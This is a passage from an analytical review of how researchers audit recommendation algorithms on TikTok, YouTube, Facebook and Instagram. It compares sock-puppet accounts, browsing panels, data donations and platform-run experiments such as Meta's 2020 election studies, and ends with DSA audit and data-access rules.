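The other half of the accounts started with only the polarising topic, although they still watched cooking videos that came up. The eight US politics accounts received 5,117 political videos over the whole period, and politics stayed at about 60 to 80 per cent of their feeds after the first day. The eight flat-earth accounts received 735 videos on their topic, the eight vaccine accounts 126, and the eight climate accounts 6. Cooking eventually took over the feeds of these last three groups.

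Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses topics prone to misinformation. They may be right, but the accounts' scripted behavior also favored cooking videos over vaccine videos. Every account watched every cooking video in full, liked it and bookmarked it, while a pro-vaccine account skipped anti-vaccine videos. TikTok could have treated those skips as a lack of interest in vaccines in general. Repeating the experiment with accounts that ignored cooking videos would help separate the two explanations.

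The supply of popular videos is another possible cause. But the team points out that vaccines and US politics fared very differently, even though their leading hashtags are similarly popular. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* went further in testing a similar explanation for the Republican skew it found. It used views, likes, shares and other engagement figures to predict how partisan the recommendations would be if engagement alone determined them, then compared this prediction with what its bots received.

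Four more accounts in the Pecher audit watched videos from both sides of US politics in January 2026. Their feeds were mostly videos critical of Donald Trump and the right. On a scale from +1 (all supportive) to −1 (all critical), the feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 in nine days. The team warns that political events at the time may account for this.

### Teenage accounts and advertising

Puppets are especially useful for studying children. Recruiting 16-year-olds and recording their feeds raises consent and privacy problems that a puppet account posing as a 16-year-old does not. The DSA bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, but its definition of advertising covers only content that the platform is paid to promote, which excludes influencers' paid endorsements.

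Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, tested both kinds of advertising on TikTok in Germany in December 2025. They paired accounts aged 16 or 17 with accounts aged 20 or 21 that had the same gender and interest. TikTok could learn the ages only from the birth dates given at registration. The accounts ran in parallel for an hour a day over ten days. The team dropped a pair interested in politics because its videos were hard to classify, which left one pair each for beauty, fitness and gaming.

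TikTok showed the six remaining accounts 7,095 videos, and an AI model classified 1,346 of them as advertising. Human checkers agreed with the model's classification of advertising type about nine times in ten. Advertisements sold by TikTok made up about 11 per cent of the videos shown to adults' accounts and 1 per cent of those shown to minors' accounts. The fitness pair differed most, with 301 of these advertisements shown to the adult's account and none to the minor's. In the beauty pair, the minor's account was shown more than the adult's, 21 compared with 6.

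Solarova and colleagues measured profiling as the share of an account's advertisements that matched its interest, minus the share on the same topic among accounts of the same age with other interests. For formal advertising, which TikTok sold, the difference was 10 to 16 percentage points for adults, with no consistent pattern for minors. For influencer and brand promotion, most of it unlabelled, the difference was 84 to 93 points for minors. They conclude that minors face profiling five to eight times as strong as adults face in formal advertising.

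That comparison changes both the user's age and the type of advertisement. For the same influencer and brand promotion, the difference for adults was 60 to 87 points. Minors still scored higher in each of the three pairs, but one account per age and interest is too few to tell how much of the gap is noise. The evidence is stronger that unlabelled promotion reaches users the same way ordinary videos do. An account that watches beauty videos gets more of them, including ones influencers are paid to make. This supports the argument about the gap in the law but doesn't show that TikTok singles out minors.

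### Following recommendations by rule

Few people use YouTube the way these puppets did, accepting whatever came next up to 20 times in a row. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, built a simulation to show how much this can matter. It has 600 users, 600 videos and five topics from Far Left to Far Right, and the more extreme a topic is, the fewer users enjoy it. The recommender suggests videos that similar users have watched. If $m_{ij}$ is how much user $i$ values video $j$, then

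$$r_{iq} = \frac{\sum_{j \in q} m_{ij}}{\sum_{j} m_{ij}}$$

is the share of topic $q$ that the user would watch without a recommender, choosing from the whole catalogue according to taste. The recommender amplifies a topic if the user ends up watching more of it than that.

In one run of the model, users picked at random from the 20 recommendations they were given, as a sock puppet with no preferences would. Among those who started with a Far Right video, the Far Right share of recommendations rose from roughly 13 to 17 per cent over 20 steps. In another run, users picked according to taste, and on average they watched fewer extreme videos than they would have without the recommender. Nothing in the model depends on politics, so the same would happen with any niche subject, such as Japanese carpentry.

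Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that puppet audits are of limited use for measuring how common rabbit holes are, unless the puppets choose videos as people do. They tried only one set of parameters and compare their model to an existence proof. The model shows that a recommender can steer a puppet that follows its recommendations towards extreme videos while steering people away from them, but it does not show that YouTube does this.

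Defenders of sock-puppet accounts can reply that a controlled test does not have to imitate an average user. The researchers who sent out résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha did not need the applicants to be typical, because they were testing whether the name changed the reply. Kaplan and colleagues make this argument for their clones, which were not meant to reproduce human behaviour, and they do not claim that real users would see effects of the same size. A user may reasonably feel that the "Not Interested" button does too little even though it has a measurable effect.

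This is a good reply when the question is whether the platform responds to a button press or a user's date of birth, although the answer holds only for the auditor's script. It does not help with questions about how many people see something. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on what real users click, and that their audit shows what would happen if users followed the recommendations. They nevertheless write in their abstract that "36.1% of users" encounter problematic recommendations, although they measured the share of trained browsers that encountered one while autoplay chose the videos.

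## The case for histories from real users

The harm a recommender does depends on what people see and what they choose to watch. Crawls and sock puppets can show that a path to extreme videos exists, but only real users' viewing histories show how many people follow it.

These records also show how viewing is distributed across users, which affects the choice of remedy. If every user stumbled on an extreme video once a month, changing the default recommendations might help a great deal. It would help much less if one user in a hundred watched nearly all the extreme videos and had already subscribed to the channels that post them.

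Researchers collect this evidence in four ways, each with its own gaps.

| Design | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial browsing panel | The web pages that recruited people visit, on the platform and elsewhere, often for years | Recommendations that people did not click; usually phones |
| Browser extension | Page contents, including recommendations, as people browse | Phone apps; anything before installation |
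| Exported account file | The company's own record of an account, across devices and back in time | Whatever the company leaves out |
| Real users clicking by an assigned rule | Recommendations to people with real histories who all behave alike | What they would have chosen for themselves |

### Four years of desktop browsing

The audience-measurement company Nielsen records the desktop browsing of a panel selected to represent the US population. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) used these records in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* to follow 309,813 people, who opened YouTube videos about 21.4 million times from January 2016 to December 2019. The researchers sorted 974 political channels into six groups, using labels from the Ribeiro crawl and the Ledwich and Zaitsev crawl. Five groups ran from far left to far right, and the sixth, "anti-woke", held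 channels that mainly oppose progressive social-justice movements.

In a typical month, only about 0.05 per cent of users got most of their political videos from far-right channels, and this group shrank slightly after late 2016. Those who remained watched more, though, and far-right channels' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17 per cent in 2016 to 0.30 per cent in 2019. The team estimated that about 335,000 Americans watched at least one far-right video in an average month.

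In sessions of 20 videos or more, far-right videos were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the start. They were also no more common in long sessions than in short ones. If recommendations were pulling people to the right, these videos should turn up more often late in a session, after YouTube has had many chances to suggest them. This test could miss a slower pull over weeks, but people who switched groups from one month to the next were more likely to move left than right.

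The team also checked which page people had open just before a far-right video. It was another YouTube video 36 per cent of the time and an outside website 41 per cent of the time. The team concluded that viewers were about twice as likely to arrive from somewhere other than a previous video, but that comparison counts YouTube's homepage as "somewhere other", even though the homepage is a page of recommendations. Grouping the homepage with previous videos raises the share that the recommender could have caused to about 44 per cent. This may still be an undercount, because a recommended video playing in one browser tab can look as if it came from a website open in another. Still, the equivalent share for mainstream left-leaning channels was 51 per cent, so far-right channels did not depend unusually heavily on recommendations.

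Members of the far-right group were also about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right news sites. All of this is consistent with their coming to YouTube already wanting such videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is not conclusive, because the panel recorded only the videos people opened. YouTube could have been offering far-right videos to thousands of people who ignored them. One video in five, including those from the conspiracy channel Infowars, had also disappeared before the team could look up its channel. The team used a classifier to guess the politics of most of these videos from what people watched around the same time.

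### Recording the recommendations as well

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, filled the biggest gap in the panel data. They recruited 1,181 Americans through the survey company YouGov to install an extension for Chrome or Firefox. Whenever a participant watched a YouTube video, the extension saved a copy of the page, which usually showed about 20 recommendations. The study ran from July to December 2020, and the median participant took part for 133 days.

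The team compiled lists of 290 extremist channels and 322 "alternative" ones that present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. Six per cent of participants watched something from an extremist channel and 15 per cent from an alternative one. Joe Rogan accounted for more than a fifth of the time spent on alternative channels. About seven people, or 0.6 per cent of participants, accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels.

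People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85 per cent of extremist views, and those who subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93 per cent of alternative views. Many participants had answered a 2018 survey with questions on hostile sexism, such as whether women who lose fairly to men typically complain of discrimination. The team's model predicts that people with the lowest hostile sexism score watch less than half a minute of alternative videos a week, while those with the highest score watch more than six hours. Racial resentment also predicted viewing, but not after the model controlled for hostile sexism.

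The survey came almost two years before the viewing record, so the recorded viewing cannot have caused those attitudes, though earlier viewing could have. Chen and colleagues point out that YouTube may have introduced some of these people to extremist channels before it changed its recommender in 2019, in which case the study observed them only after the harm had occurred.

The team counted rabbit holes by starting with every recommendation that led someone to an alternative or extremist video, then adding conditions one at a time.

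| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the current one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

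The paper emphasizes the figure in the last row, which relies on a strict definition. Someone who subscribes to one extremist channel and then discovers a dozen more through recommendations is never counted, though many people would call that a rabbit hole. The 3 per cent is best read as a minimum, as Chen and colleagues present it.

The recommendations YouTube showed are also less reassuring than the ones people followed. Participants who subscribed to at least one extremist channel received 45 per cent of all recommendations to extremist videos. The other 55 per cent went to participants with no detected subscription of this kind. This second group was far larger, so each person in it saw few, but a study of viewing alone would have missed most of these recommendations.

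### Real accounts, assigned clicks

Even when an audit records recommendations, free browsing mixes what the platform supplies with what the user wants. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes an experiment that separated the two by not letting users choose what to watch. In autumn 2020, researchers recruited 527 YouTube users, who kept their own accounts and installed a browser plug-in. Each participant started from one of 25 videos, assigned at random, and followed an assigned rule for 20 steps, such as always clicking the third recommendation. The researchers therefore fixed the behavioural policy $\pi$ while using participants' real histories $H$.

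The team scored each video's politics on a scale from −2 to +2. It first scored videos that people had shared on political Reddit forums, then trained a language model to predict scores for the rest from their titles, tags and descriptions. By the last few steps, conservatives were getting slightly more conservative recommendations than liberals, but the two groups' recommendations overlapped heavily. Recommendations drifted moderately to the right for everyone, including liberals. The researchers could not tell whether the algorithm favoured conservative videos or YouTube had more of them.

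Fourteen of the 527 participants, just under 3 per cent, ended up in what the team called a rabbit hole. Their recommendations had become more extreme than 95 per cent of all recommendations in the study and had narrowed to a small ideological range. This does not replicate the 3 per cent that Chen and colleagues found, because the two figures measure different things. The extension study counted people who, over months of ordinary browsing, chose at least one recommended video from an unfamiliar kind of channel. The click-rule experiment counted people whose recommendations became narrow and extreme within 20 forced clicks. The figures match by coincidence, and would have differed if either study had used a different cut-off.

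Using real users' histories addresses the objection that a sock puppet's history is artificial. But if the audit then follows assigned rules, such as always clicking the third recommendation, the behaviour is still artificial, because hardly anyone browses that way.

### How much of a TikTok feed is personal?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and most large platforms now offer it as a download. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth et al., 2023) analyzes files that 347 TikTok users requested and donated, covering 9.2 million video views between July 2020 and February 2022.

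TikTok files suit an exposure study unusually well. The app plays one video at a time and adds each to the viewing history, even if the user swipes it away within a second. The file is therefore close to a list of what TikTok showed, whereas a YouTube watch history leaves out every video the viewer saw listed but did not play. But the TikTok history holds only links and start times, so researchers had to infer how long people watched from the gap before the next video. The history also does not distinguish videos shown on the For You page from those reached in other ways.

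In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used these files to estimate how much of the feed responds to the individual user. They examined the first 1,000 videos for each of the 220 donors who had at least that many. They counted a video as personalized if it met any of seven conditions, such as sharing a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the user had liked, or coming from a creator whose video the user had recently watched to the end.

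A little over half of the videos met at least one condition. Some matches arise by chance, since unrelated videos often use the same hashtags. To measure this, the team swapped videos at random between users and applied the same test, which flagged about 20 per cent. It concluded that TikTok personalizes between 30 and 50 per cent of the feed. A rough calculation gives a single figure inside that range. If $p$ is the truly personalized share, and the test also flags a fifth of the remaining videos by accident, then

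$$p + 0.2\,(1 - p) = 0.5,$$

so $p$ is about 37.5 per cent. Five bots that watched, skipped, liked and followed according to fixed probabilities scored 31 per cent, between the shuffled feeds and the real ones. A study that relied on those bots would have underestimated how personal the feed becomes for actual people.

The paper also finds that liking and following drive personalization most strongly, but this part of its argument is weaker. The quarter of users with the most personalized feeds had liked 14 per cent of their videos, compared with 3 per cent in the least personalized quarter. But the test for personalization uses likes and follows. Someone who likes many videos gives later videos more chances to match one of them, so that user would score higher even if TikTok ignored likes. Vombatkere and colleagues note that earlier experiments with automated accounts reached the same conclusion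 about likes and follows, and that agreement is better evidence than the comparison between groups of donors.

### From invitation to usable file

Studies of real users lose participants and data at every stage, and these losses are seldom random. Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* against assuming that an exported file is neutral or complete just because it comes from the platform.

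Data donation studies first lose the users who decline to take part or fail to finish. In *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024) asked more than 900 German Facebook users to donate. About 80 per cent were willing, but only a third of those succeeded, or roughly a quarter of everyone asked. Studies that ask users for more have lower donation rates. In *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* (2026), 2,318 German social media users could donate files from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook or Instagram for a few euros each. Only 12.8 per cent donated anything. The rate was 7.7 per cent among YouTube users and 5.8 per cent among TikTok users, and about two thirds of the donors did not donate again six months later.

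Persuasion helps only a little. In *Can tailored recruitment messaging increase digital trace data donation compliance?*, de León, Votta and colleagues (2026) wrote to people who had refused, addressing worries such as poor digital skills, and persuaded 5 per cent of them. Asking for a longer history lowers participation, according to *How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026), largely because Facebook and Instagram take longer to deliver the file and people drop out while they wait.

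Paying for data can attract donors from outside the target population. Zannettou and colleagues paid up to $20 per person and aimed their Facebook advertisements at people in the United States, yet 52 per cent of donors lived in Africa. The team also caught 31 attempts to sell the same data twice. A more conventional approach is to fill quotas, as a Danish YouTube study published by the Nordic Council of Ministers did for age, gender and education. It collected 1,063 donations, far more than most studies. Quotas make donors resemble the population on those three traits, but donors may still differ from it in their politics or their trust in researchers.

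The files may have unintended gaps. Every TikTok file in the Zannettou collection lacked two months of likes, and 17 per cent of the videos had been deleted or made private, so nobody could check what they were about. Companies also change the format without notice. When Facebook did so during the second round of the German study, the researchers' software lost an unknown number of donations. The files also cover limited periods. TikTok's viewing history now usually goes back about three months and Instagram's seven days, so a new study in the style of Vombatkere and colleagues could no longer capture the first 1,000 videos a long-standing user watched.

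Donors can also delete data before submitting it. In the German study, 13 per cent of first-round donors did so, often removing most of a category. They deleted searches, comments and the names of people they followed. Nobody deleted any TikTok viewing history, which is good for audits of exposure. Donors may have left it alone because a list of links reveals little at a glance.

Missing phone use is mainly a problem for panels and extensions. The Nielsen data covered only desktop computers, although the share of panelists who visited YouTube in a given month was about twice as high in Nielsen's mobile panel. Chen and colleagues also did not capture phone use. The gap would be worse for TikTok, which gets about two thirds of its traffic from mobile devices, according to figures that Kaplan and colleagues cite. Exported files cover every device on which the person was logged in, which is one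 of the best reasons to use them despite their other faults.

The most direct test so far of how much this distorts the findings compares donors with a probability sample of the Dutch population. Bruns (2026) reports the results in *How Representative Are Data Donations?*, drawing on a conference talk by Ernesto de León. Of about 4,600 people invited, 500 donated. The donors were older, better educated, less left-leaning and more skilled with technology, and they trusted science more. But the relationships between personal traits and online behaviour were often similar in the two groups, though a few changed direction. Bruns takes this as a sign that the method is more robust than its critics assumed.

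That defence works for questions about relationships. If older people read more news online in both groups, donors are good enough for studying how age relates to news reading. But an audit often needs to estimate a level, such as the share of users who see extremist videos, and that estimate can be badly wrong even when every relationship is the same in both groups. Auditors cannot apply one standard correction, because the Dutch donors were older than average while donors in other studies tend to be young.

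### Six people out of five hundred

The people whom auditors most want to study are also the hardest to find. In their later work with bots that replay panel histories, Hosseinmardi and colleagues drew 24,871 viewing histories of 120 videos each from a desktop panel. Only 1.12 per cent of the histories consisted mainly of far-right news. If the same share held among 500 donors, the expected number would be

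$$500 \times 0.0112 = 5.6.$$

Chance alone would usually put the actual number between two and eleven. Even this range is optimistic, because the histories came from people who had watched at least 140 videos on a computer, and a sample of ordinary users would include many who watch less.

Six people are too few to support almost any conclusion. If two of them had first reached far-right channels through a recommendation, the estimated share among all such users would be 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 to 78 per cent. A study would need about 8,900 donors to expect 100 people like these six, which would mean inviting roughly 116,000 users at the German donation rate for YouTube. The same arithmetic would apply to rare experiences in donated chatbot sessions.

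The problem gets worse if these users are less willing to take part, and some evidence suggests they are. YouGov's survey for Chen and colleagues included 1,000 people chosen because they had earlier expressed strong racial or gender resentment. Of these, 97 installed the extension, or about 10 per cent, compared with 39 per cent of the nationally representative group. Some may have used a different browser, so reluctance may not explain the whole gap. But if people with far-right histories were a quarter as likely to donate as everyone else, a study of 500 donors would include one or two of them on average, and about one such study in four would include none.

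The usual remedy is to oversample, meaning to recruit more of the rare group than its share of the population, and then to weight the results. Each person in group $g$ gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{\text{share of } g \text{ in the population}}{\text{share of } g \text{ in the sample}}.$$

If a study draws half its participants from a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population, researchers weight each member of that group by 0.02 in the overall figures. They can then describe the rare group in detail without exaggerating its size.

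Oversampling requires knowing in advance who belongs to the group. Chen and colleagues used old survey answers as a guide because they could not see people's viewing before recruiting them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues could select on viewing itself because the panel had already recorded it. They took every history in their two heavier far-right categories, but found only 58 among the panel's 87,988 members, including 17 in the heaviest category.

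Weighting corrects only for traits that the researchers have measured and included. In the extension study, people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2016 made up 33 per cent of survey respondents but 19 per cent of those who installed the extension, both after weighting. Most of the extremist channels were on the far right, so the study probably undercounted their audience. Adding past votes to the weights would correct the share of Trump voters, but it would correct the audience estimate only if Trump voters who let academics record their browsing watch the same videos as those who refuse.

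## The case for access through the platform

A study of 500 data donors might include six people who watch mostly far-right news, while the company's own logs include everyone on the platform who does. For *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to measure what every active US adult on them was shown. The study covered 231 million Facebook accounts and 200 million Instagram accounts, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Sources that had repeatedly published falsehoods supplied only 1.1 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw, but 23 per cent of Facebook accounts received nearly 80 per cent of this content. For the most exposed 2.5 per cent, or almost six million accounts, such sources supplied about 60 per cent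 of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

Complete logs still lack a counterfactual. The stronger argument for working with the company is that it can supply one by randomizing. Let $Y_i(a)$ be an outcome for user $i$, such as the share of political posts in the feed, under version $a$ of the recommender. If the company assigns users to versions 0 and 1 at random, the two groups differ only by chance at the start, and the difference between their averages estimates

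$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[\,Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\,].$$

In experiments run through the platform, users keep their own histories and click on whatever they like, so the auditor doesn't need a script or a theory of why people click. In Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, calls such experiments "the holy grail" of research on social media and politics.

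Companies constantly run experiments on their recommendation systems for their own purposes, and Twitter published one about its own timeline, but outsiders can seldom run them. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (Tucker and Allen, 2025) discusses one exception, a study that reranked people's feeds without the company's help.

The objection to access through the platform is that the company being audited decides whether the audit takes place. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* compares the situation with research on drugs, tobacco and food, where industry influence is well documented. Academics in those fields can often produce their own data, for example by buying cigarettes and testing them, but they cannot obtain Facebook's recommender to test in a laboratory.

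### Replacing the ranked feed

The largest test of both views is the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, in which Meta's researchers worked with 17 outside academics. Meta placed invitations at the top of users' feeds in August 2020. Users who accepted answered up to five surveys and shared their activity on the platform, as Iyer (2023) explains in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

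Guess led the experiment most directly relevant to recommenders. It covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users and ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Meta gave a randomly chosen group a feed that showed the newest posts first, while the control group kept the usual ranked feed.

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the chronological feed's share of content from untrustworthy sources was more than two thirds higher than the ranked feed's, and its share of uncivil content was almost half as large. Posts from politically like-minded sources made up 48.1 per cent of the chronological feed and 53.7 per cent of the ranked one. Posts from the opposing side made up 18.7 and 20.7 per cent. Relative to the chronological feed, Facebook's ranking therefore amplified like-minded sources by about 12 per cent and opposing ones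 by about 11 per cent, at the expense of sources in between.

Three months of this did not detectably change people's views on political issues, their dislike of the other party, their political knowledge or whether they said they had voted. Other experiments in the project had similar results. One removed reshared posts from the feed, and *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes another that showed people fewer posts from their own political side. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues reported a fourth in July 2026.

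| Change to the feed | Participants | Effect on exposure | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | On Facebook, more untrustworthy and less uncivil content | None detected |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Less political news, including from untrustworthy sources | None detected, although people knew less about the news |
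| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | About a third less like-minded content | None detected |
| No posts from repeat publishers of falsehoods | Nearly 16,000 | About 70% less of the targeted content | None detected |

These are good experiments, and their agreement is hard to dismiss, but their findings are narrower than the headlines suggested. They estimated the effect of changing one person's feed while everyone else's stayed the same. Each participant's friends still had ranked feeds, so a person with the chronological feed kept seeing posts that friends had found through the algorithm. Abolishing ranking for the whole country could have a larger or different effect.

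The changes were also small compared with everything else that shapes a person's politics. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, calculates in the UTS article that the fourth experiment removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. He is not surprised that this didn't shift attitudes formed over decades.

Working with Meta did not solve the problem of relying on volunteers either. For the reshares experiment, 14.6 million users saw the invitation and 1.3 per cent consented. Iyer reports that the experiment's control group spent 73 per cent more time on Facebook each day than the average US user. The researchers weighted their results for political leaning, number of friends, days active and other traits. Random assignment makes the treatment and control groups comparable with each other, but applying the results to people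 who ignored the invitation depends entirely on the weights.

### Sixty-three emergency measures

A randomized experiment also needs a control condition that does not change. In early November 2020, partway through the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook to limit the spread of false claims of voter fraud. These changes altered the ranked feed that the control group was using. Guess and colleagues did not report them in their paper.

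Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, tried to estimate how much this mattered. They used a separate Meta dataset that counts how often users viewed links to news sites, and classified more than a thousand sites using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent rating site. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sites was around 24 per cent lower than in the surrounding months. Ratings from NewsGuard gave similar results.

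Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. This is the two-thirds difference above, measured against the chronological feed instead of the ranked one. Bagchi and colleagues argued that the emergency changes could explain much of the difference. Readers who don't take those changes into account might conclude that Facebook's everyday algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed would.

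A rough calculation shows how much is at stake. The experiment ran for 40 days before 3 November and 51 days from then on. Suppose that the changes cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24 per cent for those 51 days and left the chronological feed alone. If $x$ is the normal ranked feed's share of such content, as a fraction of the chronological feed's share, then

$$\frac{40}{91}\,x + \frac{51}{91}\,(0.76\,x) = 0.591,$$

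so $x$ is about 0.68. The normal ranked feed would then have shown 32 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, rather than 41 per cent less. On these numbers, the critics have shown that the effect was probably exaggerated, but not that it pointed the wrong way.

The calculation can't settle the matter, because the two teams measured different things. Guess and colleagues counted posts from sources with at least two reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues counted views of news links. The 24 per cent figure also comes from comparing periods, so it lacks the random assignment that made the original experiment persuasive. The election changed what people posted, and Bagchi and colleagues point out that if false stories surged in November, the emergency measures did more than the 24 per cent figure suggests.

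The same measures widened the gap in untrustworthy content between the ranked and chronological feeds, so they don't obviously explain why the chronological feed left attitudes unchanged. But they narrowed the gap between groups in the experiment that removed untrustworthy sources, because Meta had already reduced such content in the control group's feeds. Rizoiu's objection that this experiment tested extra cleaning on an already scrubbed platform is therefore the more serious one for the experiment's finding about attitudes.

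*Science*, which had published the original paper, published the critique in September 2024 with a reply from the original authors. They said their results had always been relative to the algorithm Facebook was using at the time and their conclusions stood. They also pointed out that their paper had warned a different ranking system might give different results. Meta told the journal's editor that it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who had observed the project from the inside, told the editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much.

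These accounts are compatible. A company can announce emergency measures without giving researchers what they need to interpret an experiment, and Bagchi and colleagues say that the public still does not know the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes. In their reply, Guess and colleagues also concede the main point about interpretation, since a result that holds only for the algorithm of late 2020 does not describe "Facebook's algorithm" in general. They had registered their analysis in advance, so they could not adjust it to suit the data, but Meta was under no similar constraint. A company that knows when researchers are watching could change its recommender to look better. There is no sign that Meta did so here, and it had a different, obvious reason to act in November 2020.

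### Independence by permission

Guess described the project as a successful model for collaboration between companies and academics. Wagner, whose job was to judge whether it was one, concluded that it was not. He wrote in *Science* that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the academics had "independence by permission". He had watched about 350 online meetings, read drafts and emails, and interviewed 41 people.

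The academics had real protections. Meta could reject a proposed study only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds, according to Princeton SPIA, and it could not suppress findings. The academics took no money from Meta, and their lead authors had the final say on the text. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner explained why he thought these protections were not enough.

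Meta paid for the research and kept the raw data. The outside researchers could check code and watch Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen, but they never had individual records on their own computers. They also had to choose from changes that Facebook could already make. Some wanted to design new versions of the feed that might reduce polarization, but Meta refused.

Access also depended on knowing what to ask for. One team wanted data on who was connected to whom but understood that it could not have any. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that network data would have been possible. Meta said the remark referred to a different kind of network data, used in another of the project's papers. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. But former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer precise questions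 truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer anything.

The order of publication was also an issue, because Meta's researchers expected the experiments to show the smallest effects and recommended finishing those papers first. There were good reasons to agree, since the experiments were quicker to analyze and editors at top journals like causal results. But the first headlines were mostly about Facebook not being to blame. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, cited the papers as further evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarization. *Science* objected to Clegg's interpretation, and Wagner thought the journal was right.

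The argument has since moved to who controlled the measurements. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) agree that companies have too much power over data but deny that the project let Meta control how variables were coded. In *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, the critics answer that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures.

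Another paper from the project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, describes how the work was divided. Meta and the research organization NORC collected the data, and Meta wrote the code that turned raw records into variables, which the academics reviewed and approved. This arrangement gives some support to both sides. The academics had a veto, and a careful reviewer can find a mistake in code. But reviewing code cannot reveal a fact that is absent from it, such as a temporary change to the feed. The emergency measures went unreported without anyone having to falsify or censor anything, which is the best evidence that academics' control over a paper's text does not make the study independent.

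### When the company's data are wrong

Even researchers who can freely analyze a company's data may be working with flawed data. Social Science One, a research consortium based at Harvard, was founded with Facebook to give academics data on social media and democracy. In 2021 Facebook admitted that its data left out US users with no detectable political affiliation. *Identifying and addressing data asymmetries so as to enable (better) science* reports that these were almost half of Facebook's US users, and that at least 110 researchers had already received the data.

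An error of this kind can bias the results as well as shrink the sample. Suppose political posts make up 10 per cent of the feeds of users with a detectable affiliation and 2 per cent of everyone else's. If the two groups are equally large, the true average is 6 per cent, but a dataset without the second group gives 10 per cent. Collecting more of the same data would only make researchers more confident in the wrong figure. Standard errors do not account for this bias, because they measure chance variation among the records the company supplied.

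Outsiders therefore need something to check the company's data against. Bagchi and colleagues could question one Meta dataset only because they had another, which Meta has not updated since 2022. Independent records would be better. If a few hundred users let researchers record their feeds with a browser extension and let the company release its logs of the same sessions, the researchers could identify any posts missing from the logs. The sample would be too small to describe the whole platform but large enough to reveal an error affecting half of its users.

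### Audits and data access under the DSA

The DSA tries to replace the company's permission with a legal right. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10 per cent of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use each month. The European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to this group in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Three of the Act's provisions are easily confused because all involve outsiders checking a platform.

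| Provision | Who does the checking | What they examine | Who lets them in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 37 | An audit firm that the company pays | Whether the company meets its duties under the Act | The company hires the firm, as the law requires |
| Article 40(12) | Researchers who study systemic risks | Data that are publicly accessible on the platform | The company, which handles applications |
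| Article 40(4) | Researchers whom a regulator has vetted | Non-public data needed to study systemic risks | The regulator in the country where the company is based |

Systemic risks include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health or children. Companies must assess these risks themselves, and the Article 37 auditors check their work every year. As in accounting, the auditor compares a company's conduct with a list of obligations. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, caution that the resulting documents do not establish whether users are safe.

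Paid auditors do not always approve. In 2026, Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people toward less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. But a finding of this kind concerns whether a company met a duty, and does not estimate how a recommender changes what people see.

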